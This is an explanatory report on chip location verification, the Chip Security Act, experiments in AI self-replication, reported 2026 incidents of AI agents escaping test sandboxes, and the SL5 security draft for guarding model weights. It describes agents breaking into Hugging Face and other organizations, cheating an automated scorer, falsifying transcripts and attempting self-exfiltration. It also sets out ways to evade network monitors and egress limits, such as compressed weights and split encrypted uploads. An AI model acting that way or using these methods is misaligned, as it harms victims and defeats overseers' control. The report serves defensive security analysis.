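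Nvidia's location verification technology can indicate where its GPUs are. An Nvidia official said the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers would indicate a chip's location about as precisely as other internet-based services can, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have more security features than earlier ones.

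On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States, but did not say when the requirement would start. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records also feed BIS audits.

The software is free and monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia has sold millions of data center GPUs, so most are presumably still unmonitored. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment, which is sensible because a customer that controls a server can probably stop the monitoring program. Stopping it is much easier than forging a signed reply, so Nvidia would need to follow up quickly when a customer's chips stop reporting.

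### The Chip Security Act

Reuters reported in May 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, was planning a bill that would make regulators write rules for tracking exported chips and would stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed. The Chip Security Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced that month and Foster cosponsored in the House, is about detecting chip diversion.

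The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July, senators planned to add it to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip bill will probably become law, but it had not as of December 4.

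The Act might not lead to location verification even if it passes. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists timed messages from a landmark as one of several acceptable mechanisms. It also allows a company with US headquarters to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of its chips. The March 2026 version also accepts periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, and the Commerce Department chooses which mechanism to require.

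In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so a buyer could rearrange its equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman, who has no legal training, also thinks the March text gives the Commerce Department too long to impose a requirement, up to a year after the Act becomes law. If Commerce required only scheduled inventories, the rule would have the same weakness that was allegedly exploited with the dummy servers.

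### A registry, and chips sent back by courier

Landmarks can measure only chips that respond, so several proposals add a central registry. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS keep a registry of each chip's serial number, owner and location. BIS could then notice when two companies reported the same chip, or when a registered chip never came online. Including resales abroad would require cooperation from resellers and foreign governments, which Avellar and Grunewald concede may not be available everywhere.

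The registry would also allow a low-tech check. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The deadline is meant to be too short for an owner to bring a chip back from another country. Staff would examine the chip, check for swapped serial numbers and send it back, perhaps lending the owner a replacement in the meantime.

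These requests would cover a gap in location verification, because a chip in a warehouse can be trucked to a post even if it cannot respond to a landmark server. But they would be slow, and each post would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few countries where the risk of diversion is high, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

### Backdoors, costs and feasibility

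Critics of tracking worry that a chip that reports its location could also spy on its owner or shut down on command. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its products, according to The Decoder, and Nvidia denies there are any. Vietnam Star reported that Nvidia told CNBC "There is no kill switch" when it announced its monitoring software.

Supporters reply that the Act rules such features out, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the passage it cites only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring them, which on its own would leave a manufacturer free to add them.

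Timing a chip's reply does not require any ability to turn the chip off, but the fear of a shutoff is understandable because some of the same people want both. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

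Privacy depends on the design. A landmark needs only the chip's identity and response time, while Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia much more, including performance data, so a customer could reasonably object to Fleet Intelligence but accept landmarks. Verification could also help protect privacy, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that cloud customers could use it to confirm that their data stays in the countries required by law.

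The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. But less than three weeks after his account appeared, Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds, so at least a rough version must be feasible. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype already works on Nvidia's H100 chips.

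The direct cost looks small. Using figures from an earlier paper by Brass and Aarne, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware development would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about 0.5% of what Nvidia made in its latest quarter from selling less advanced chips in China. These estimates exclude the cost to customers of investigating false alarms.

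Sellers are more worried about delays. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that new US export rules were already adding a layer of compliance for properly vetted customers in Malaysia, but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approved. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly argues that the government could approve more exports if it had some way to check where the chips went. Beijing objected in July to the plan to put the Act and two other chip bills into the defense bill, as Chow (2026) describes in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

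### Moved chips and copied weights

Suppose an AI system forged a shipping order and a carrier took 100 of its operator's servers to another continent. Their replies would reach the old landmark too late, or stop if the new holder didn't connect them. Daily checks would reveal either sign within about a day, far sooner than a count every 90 days. The AI could not hide the move by editing its operator's inventory, because the manufacturer or a regulator would hold the measurements, and it could not sign replies without the chips' keys.

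A shorter move might pass unnoticed, because a verifier with an accuracy of 20 miles at best could not tell apart two data centers in the same city. The Act would not cover a move within the United States, since it applies to chips exported or transferred abroad. An operator worried about its own AI would have to adopt location verification voluntarily, as Alphabet reportedly has.

Reassigned hardware is even harder to detect, because it still reports the right location. Someone has to check who is using the chips. In November 2026, Faisal reported in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that Nvidia was demanding these lists before allocating GPUs to neoclouds. That month BIS began requiring licenses for overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Both measures depend on customers identifying themselves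 truthfully.

Location verification does not detect weights that leave as a copy, whether over a network or on a drive in someone's bag. The chips that run the copy also respond to location checks on time, because they have not moved, and they may be there legally.

To find the copy, a verifier would need to know what each cluster of chips was running. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* treats this as a separate research problem from locating the chips. Each cluster could report a digital fingerprint of the weights it had loaded, which the verifier would compare with those of authorized copies. But changing a single number in the weights would change a simple fingerprint, so the verifier would also need a way to recognize altered copies.

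*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a more ambitious design, in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip enforces rules on its use. If such processors were strong enough, a regulator could control the chips remotely without needing to know where they were. Chips already in use do not have these processors.

Reporting would also have to cover fairly small clusters. Two servers with eight H100 chips each together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to run a one-terabyte model. The BIS license requirement starts at 12 million points of processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s. A reporting rule with the same threshold would miss a copy running on 16 H100s, and no plausible threshold would cover small models running on household devices.

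## Experiments and incidents in which AI models spread or escaped

In 2026 two research teams measured how well AI agents could install working copies of a model on other machines. The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. Weights moved in the experiments, but neither company has reported that any moved in the incidents. None of these events would have changed a count of servers and drives.

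### Copying a model to another server

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. The study was done for Palisade Research, a US nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. With one written instruction and no further help, the agent had to get into the server, copy over the weights and the software that runs them, and start the model. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests.

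| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
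| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

Qwen is a family of open-weight models, meaning its developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, publishes the weights for anyone to download. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from the rates they report because they wanted to measure ability. This makes a big difference for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs. Refusals are weak protection, though, because the Qwen models often went ahead when the researchers presented the same task as a contest or a safety test.

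Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 transferred the weights in 35 of 36 runs. Because Opus 4 could already break in every time, most of the improvement came from handling very large files and setting up the software, which are ordinary engineering skills that developers want their models to have.

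### Why Claude and GPT copied a different model

Air and colleagues could only exchange text with Claude and GPT, which run on servers that their developers control. The models' own weights were never on the test machine, so the researchers put a copy of Qwen there for the agents to use instead.

The 81% therefore measures how often Opus 4.6 can install a model when someone has already given it the files. The experiment did not test whether Opus 4.6 could reach the systems where Anthropic stores its weights, get permission to read them or send them out past any egress limit, all of which it would have to do to copy itself. The model it installed, Qwen3.5-122B, was also weaker, succeeding in only 19% of its own attempts.

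Qwen's results are closer to real self-replication because the agent's own weights were on the machine and it copied them, but those weights were already public. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models, instead of copying the local files. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. If the target machine downloads the files directly, a monitor on the agent's own network has no large outgoing transfer to detect.

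An AI with heavily guarded weights might use the same method to install a public model on an outside machine and give it instructions. The public model would be less capable, but the AI's own secret weights could stay in the data center.

### How the test machines differed from a guarded data center

Each target ran a simple web application with one known type of weakness, and had no firewall for web traffic, no limit on repeated attempts and no intrusion detection. The application also held login details for the whole machine, which Air and colleagues say is rare in real applications. The agent was told which machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, it would have to find a vulnerable machine with suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle to such copying today.

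In most runs, the agent and its target were in separate containers (isolated software environments) on the same GPU server, so a copy could succeed without any data leaving that server.

In one trial, the researchers rented four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model copied itself to the second machine, and each new copy then attacked the next machine. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. The cloud providers' inventories would have listed the same servers in the same racks throughout, although their network records should show tens of gigabytes passing between customers' machines at each step.

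Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. That seems right for a bank or a hospital, but staff at an AI company move models between servers all the time, so the traffic might not stand out there. The transfer could also be quick, since the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B would cross a 10-gigabit link in about a minute and a half. Air and colleagues also found that the agents used several transfer methods, so a monitor that looks for only one would miss the others.

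The speed of copying makes detection harder. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder.

### Small models on household devices

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied whether small models could spread across much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens, Android TV boxes and other household devices (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). The team tested the steps separately. In one evaluation, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get inference running, which means getting a model to produce output on the device. It succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware.

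To find out how large a model such devices could support, the team bought 15 off-brand TV boxes for about $55 each, or about $825 in total, and split Google's open model Gemma4-26B across them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*). The cluster produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*), so a 500-token answer would take more than 20 minutes. The test is evidence of what the hardware can do, but people set up the cluster, so it doesn't show whether a model could do that by itself.

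The team tested the whole process only in a simplified form. GLM-5.2, an open model much larger than the ones meant to run on these devices, spread to all eight devices on a small network in four of five trials. The devices were emulated Android devices, and the researchers had left a way to access them without a password. Saxton reports that the researchers call the result an upper bound and acknowledge, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

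Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small models able to copy their own weights from device to device may be possible soon after.

In *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices*, published by the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) called the claims exaggerated and premature. In Japan, クラウド Watch's *Anthropicが「AIワーム」を予告 「恐怖をあおる」との批判も* (2026) reported criticism that Anthropic was stoking fear.

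The forecast for the end of the year is modest, since it concerns only performance in the simplified tests, and the assumption of fast progress is plausible. In Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs. The critics have a point about spread to real homes, which is much less certain, because the test removed an obstacle that a real device might present.

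Even a successful replicator of this kind would spread slowly and have little computing power. Stanciuc reports that each copy would take a day or more. A criminal network called Kimwolf once took over more than two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes. A network that large would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or five ordinary AI servers. Its owner could not easily use that power for one big model, because home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a server.

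Physical tracking is little help with TV boxes, because no operator keeps an inventory of other people's boxes and an infected box doesn't move. The best evidence would be in internet providers' records, because a spreading model has to send large files between devices that normally have no reason to communicate. A provider that noticed this could disconnect the affected customers. Zhou and Freeman warn that such a model would otherwise be hard to stop, because nobody could shut it down from one central place.

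### What an agent leaves when it leaves a sandbox

The experiments measured what models can do when told to copy a model. Air and colleagues summarize the mixed evidence on whether models would try without being told. In one earlier study, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. But the UK's AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even though the models' measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

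News reports in July 2026 used "escaped" to mean that AI models had got out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software. A sandbox for testing agents typically contains the agent's tools, such as a command line and a browser, while the model often runs on other servers. Its weights then stay on those servers even if its commands reach machines outside the sandbox.

To relocate, the agent would also have to obtain the weights, transfer them and have suitable hardware ready at the destination. Obtaining the weights was easy in Palisade's Qwen trials, because the model ran in the same container as its tools and could read its own weight files.

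### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The most serious incident began during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and use security weaknesses. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a series of warnings that came before anyone understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training runs have reached the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads staff to unusual agent activity, but they let the test continue |
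| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software store, and take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again through a different weakness |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert warns OpenAI of agent activity inside its own network |
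| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. When OpenAI realized its agents were responsible, they had been on the internet for 12 days, and almost eight weeks had passed since the first unauthorized access in May. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

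Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the work. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the agents' messages and reasoning on site at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

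The agents were trying to cheat on the test, which did not require them to move themselves to other computers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to deceive the automated scorer and for clues in Hugging Face's systems about how it worked.

The agents took passwords and other credentials, four private code repositories and some private data. OpenAI does not report that they took any weights. The largest file whose size it gives was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth of a terabyte, so an alarm set to detect a copy of a large model would probably not have gone off. The agents also split a 16-megabyte archive into five encrypted parts before uploading it, which is a good reason to measure the total traffic leaving a network as well as the size of each file.

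A loss could have occurred even though none was reported. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and obtained credentials tied to several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Wijk and colleagues cannot determine whether there was a loss, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise.

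OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives. To protect the weights, it moved the models' checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. The models were reported shut down by July 23, but six days later staff found another version from the same family and shut that down too. A complete register of checkpoints, of the kind NIST's control on information location would support, could have helped staff find it sooner.

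As far as anyone knows, shutting the models down was enough to stop them, because they had been running on OpenAI's servers all along. The models had run commands on Hugging Face's machines and left a small control program there, but that program only carried out instructions and was not a copy of the model.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, so that the log showed one command while the agent ran another. The falsifications they found were small trials meant to deceive the scorer, not the staff, but the investigators could not rule out subtler changes. This is a reason to keep network logs on a separate device that the agents cannot reach.

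OpenAI disclosed another case the day before it announced this one. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had paused a model before release because the model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Posting to GitHub takes only an ordinary internet connection.

### Claude in three outside organizations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems in six of them. These six runs involved three organizations and three models: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model.

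Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, so Claude could get online without breaking out. When it found real companies online, it mostly took them for part of the exercise.

In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four runs, it recognized that the system was real but continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

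Anthropic says that Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape in any of these cases. This is the company's own account, published while it was still discussing an independent review with METR. It is plausible because the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, and Claude kept working on its assigned task.

Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to detect its incidents. The earliest were in April, and it found them on July 24, 12 to 16 weeks later. The two victims it had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything. A data center that counted its equipment every 90 days might have completed a full count in that time without finding a discrepancy.

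### How much hardware a model needs

The models in these experiments and incidents differ greatly in size, and so does the equipment a copy would need. The figures assume half a byte per parameter for Gemma4-26B and two bytes per parameter for Qwen3.6-27B. The largest model is hypothetical because leading developers rarely publish their models' sizes.

| Model | Size of weights | Hardware that can run it |
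|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.77 GB | A cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory |
| Gemma4-26B | About 13 GB | 15 TV boxes, very slowly |
| Qwen3.6-27B | About 54 GB | One Nvidia A100 GPU, rented for $1–2 an hour |
| Qwen3.5-122B | About 119 GB | Two H100 GPUs, rented for $5–8 an hour |
| A model with 1 trillion parameters at one byte each | 1,000 GB | 16 H100 GPUs in two servers, about $40–64 an hour at the same prices |

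Saxton ran the smallest of these on the computer that controls the lights in his house. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. A model this small can fit on almost any computer, but it would probably achieve little there.

The models in the middle of the table are more worrying, since Qwen3.6-27B can already copy itself to a poorly protected server. Air and colleagues note that it is small enough for high-end consumer hardware, so someone could run it on a gaming computer at home, which data center inventories and chip registries are unlikely to list. Its weights are public, so no company would be missing anything either.

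Frontier models still need large servers, and Watkins told Live Science that the resources involved made it not currently feasible for something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself. TV boxes and most company servers are indeed too small. But renting a large enough server for $64 an hour would not be much of an obstacle for anyone with a stolen payment card or a willing accomplice, and getting the weights out would be harder.

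If an escaped copy ran on rented servers, the server owner's inventory would show nothing unusual, because the same servers would still be in their racks and rented to a paying customer.

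## The SL5 draft standard: slow network exits and guarded physical media

Anyone with money can rent a server large enough to run a stolen frontier model, so the operator's best defense is to keep the weights from getting out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a data center whose network exit is too slow to carry a large model in any useful time. Anyone who wanted the weights quickly would then have to copy them to a drive, so the rules on who may handle drives would help protect them.

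### RAND's five security levels

The name SL5 comes from the 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues. They sorted attackers into five groups by their people, time and money, and defined a security level (SL) for each. A developer reaches a level if it could probably stop the attackers in that group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
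| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

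The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level, SL5, into instructions companies could follow. Its partner is the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. According to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group plans to deliver a draft technical standard and a roadmap. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026. They want AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

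Version 0.1 covers only the measures that a company would have to start on early, because buildings and chips take years to design. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalog, filling in blanks and adding guidance to some controls. They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

The SL5 draft standard is meant mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would earn more by using its best models for internal research than by having them serve customers, so it could cut those models off from the internet.

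### A closed network with enclaves inside it

The protected network has no connection to any outside network. It can cover several buildings joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. All the hardware sits in "Red Zones", which are windowless, radio-shielded areas that follow US government rules for rooms holding classified intelligence.

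This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the systems that need the weights themselves, such as those for training and running the model. Each enclave must fit in a single building, and enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly to each other.

Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments that an AI model designs run on confined machines outside the enclave. This keeps the model's tools separate from its weight files, unlike in Palisade's Qwen trials.

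### How long two terabytes take

The draft standard's most important measure against AI self-exfiltration is an addition to SC-7(10), NIST's control on preventing exfiltration. It requires the operator to install hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave each enclave. The time needed to send out a copy of the model is the copy's size in bits divided by the speed of the link.

Two terabytes take about 27 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second but about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The 1-megabit speed is only an illustration, because Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a limit and expect each operator to set one based on the size of its models and the attackers it fears.

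An AI system with administrator privileges cannot override a hardware limit or a physically blocked port. The limit would still hold if every monitor failed to detect the copying.

A slow exit also slows legitimate work. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 AI agents each producing 50 tokens a second. OpenAI had about 1,200 agents running in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less, such as removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, or sending only a general plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. They acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output that must cross the boundary.

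Even a very slow link can carry commands, however, so a model could still direct weaker models outside its enclave.

### Compressed weights

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the files. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied how far that compression can go. Developers already compress models two- or fourfold to run them cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately. A thief can compress further and repair the damage later with some extra training.

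In the main experiment, Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The repair used one billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data. After it, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was only 1.6% lower than the original's.

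The results for a model with 7 billion parameters were less impressive. At about 1.5 bits per parameter it scored 48.5 on the same exam, while its developer, Alibaba, reported about 70 for the original. Brown and colleagues gave it a much shorter repair, so a thief who spent longer on the repair might do better. They also suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters could shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, not on a test of the repaired model.

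The table applies several compression ratios to the same two terabytes. The last column uses the study's formula, in which the operator has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day and the thief goes undetected for T days with probability (1 − p)^T. Here p is 2%, an invented figure.

| Compression | Data to send | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second | Chance of finishing undetected at 1 megabit per second |
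|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 GB | 27 minutes | 185 days | 2% |
| 4-fold | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 46 days | 39% |
| 16-fold | 125 GB | Under 2 minutes | 12 days | 79% |
| 100-fold | 20 GB | 16 seconds | 2 days | 96% |

A speed limit that looks strict enough for the full files may therefore be much too loose for compressed ones. To make a copy compressed 16-fold take as long to steal as the full files, 185 days, the operator would have to cut the speed to about 62 kilobits per second, which is enough for only about 40 of the agents above. However, a thief who has to hide the data among ordinary traffic can use only part of the link. With a tenth of it, stealing the compressed copy would take about 116 days instead of 12.

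Brown and colleagues tested three defenses: making weights harder to compress, making them harder to find, and adding a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a recovered copy as the operator's. They prefer the watermark because it requires few resources and is reasonably robust. It could help identify a file, somewhat as a serial number identifies a drive. If the operator gave every authorized copy a different pattern, the watermark might also show which copy was leaked. A watermark can't stop a theft, but it can help to reconstruct one if somebody obtains the leaked copy and examines it.

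### Limits that developers already use

At least one developer has limited its network exits. In 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" for the secure environments that hold its weights, along with a rule that two people must authorize access to them. Anthropic described these measures as protection against non-state attackers and expected its first version to have faults.

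This arrangement is weaker than the SL5 draft's. Anthropic sells access to its models, so the servers that run them have to send answers to the outside world. Brown and colleagues estimated that compression could shorten the theft of a model's weights over such a server's network from months to days. Sending pictures, speech or video increases the risk, because it requires a faster network exit than sending only text.

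### When a courier is faster than the cable

The draft requires any transfer too large for the enclave's network limit to go on encrypted physical media. Taking a two-terabyte drive across town in two hours moves data at about 2.2 gigabits per second, more than 2,000 times as fast as a 1-megabit-per-second link. The drive is therefore the obvious choice for anyone who wants to move that much data quickly, whether a legitimate user or a thief.

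Even a thief willing to move data out slowly would probably need a drive, because data sent out of an enclave arrives on another machine in the same closed network, which has no link to the internet. To get it any further, the thief would have to find a connection that should not exist, use some hidden signal, or get a person to carry the data out. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks in the enclaves to guard against hidden signals, and mention that an advanced model might be able to send messages by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its hardware.

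Brown and colleagues assumed that the thief was outside the building and could not plug in a USB drive, so their transfer times don't apply to a copy that someone carries out. The defense against that kind of theft consists of doors, people, ports and records.

### Two people, an escort and a key

The draft sorts staff into five "sensitivity levels" and reserves the highest, SenL-5, for people with custody of weights. Anyone else who enters a Red Zone, including a supplier's repair staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and someone must log everything the visitor does. Two authorized people must be present at all times. A second person might have noticed the worker at Los Alamos plugging in a flash drive that no inventory listed.

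Each entrance and exit has two interlocking doors that let people through one at a time, with sensors to detect anyone following close behind. These doors show who is leaving but not what they are carrying. Version 0.1 does not require guards to search people for drives as they leave, although NIST's optional exit checks could fill that gap.

Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights and on the keys that encrypt them, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The operator can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. The rule matters most when staff write the weights to a drive. If the keys travel separately, someone who steals the encrypted drive from a van can't read it, so a thief would do better to make an extra copy at one end of the trip, while the system is handling the weights legitimately.

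The people who approve writing one drive should therefore also confirm that the system wrote only one. They could record its serial number, a digital fingerprint of its contents and the key that opens it, and the receiving site could check all three. Thiergart and colleagues ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" but give no details.

### Controls that the draft leaves to other standards

Version 0.1 has no controls of its own for keeping an inventory of drives, handling media or disposing of old equipment. This omission is less serious than it seems, because Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to include most of the controls in existing high-security standards. They plan to build the full version on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. But a company that followed version 0.1 alone could secure the room well without having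 to keep a list of the drives in it.

The supply chain controls mainly cover incoming hardware. The operator inspects important hardware for tampering before first use and periodically afterwards, and tests a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery. It also keeps an inventory of its suppliers, which would help trace a batch of compromised parts but not a missing drive.

The draft's ban on wireless devices in Red Zones could make tracking harder, because it presumably covers radio tags and their readers. The operator would then have to rely on barcodes, wired sensors and people.

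RAND's newer *Baseline Security Controls*, part of a 2026 guide to securing AI systems, is less ambitious but does cover disposal. It calls for operators to store decommissioned hardware securely, track its chain of custody and destroy it. The stated aim is to prevent anyone from recovering model weights from discarded or relocated equipment. Morgan Stanley's drives illustrate the danger, though they held customer records rather than weights.

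RAND also recommends guards, badges, biometric checks, cameras and access logs, with recordings and logs kept for 90 days. Ninety days may be too short. Anthropic discovered the break-ins from its security tests after 12 to 16 weeks, when footage from the earliest days could already have been deleted, and a transfer at 1 megabit per second could take twice as long as the recordings are kept. Storage is cheap, so an operator that holds valuable weights should probably keep its door logs for years.

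These physical controls apply to companies that run their own computers. The corresponding design-stage list for cloud computing does not cover custody, so a developer that rents its servers would again depend on its contract.

### A model as an insider

Thiergart and colleagues call AI models that try to exfiltrate themselves a "distinct form of insider threat". They argue that the defenses against such models overlap substantially with those against foreign states. Version 0.1 contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, but they expect later versions to deal with the problem more directly.

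The argument holds for the physical measures, since a slow link limits a model as much as a spy and a locked door stops a person regardless of who sent them. It is much less convincing for measures that depend on judging people, such as background checks, interviews with references and restrictions on future employment, because these do not apply to a model. The draft also expects models to do important security engineering, so a model might help maintain the system that confines it.

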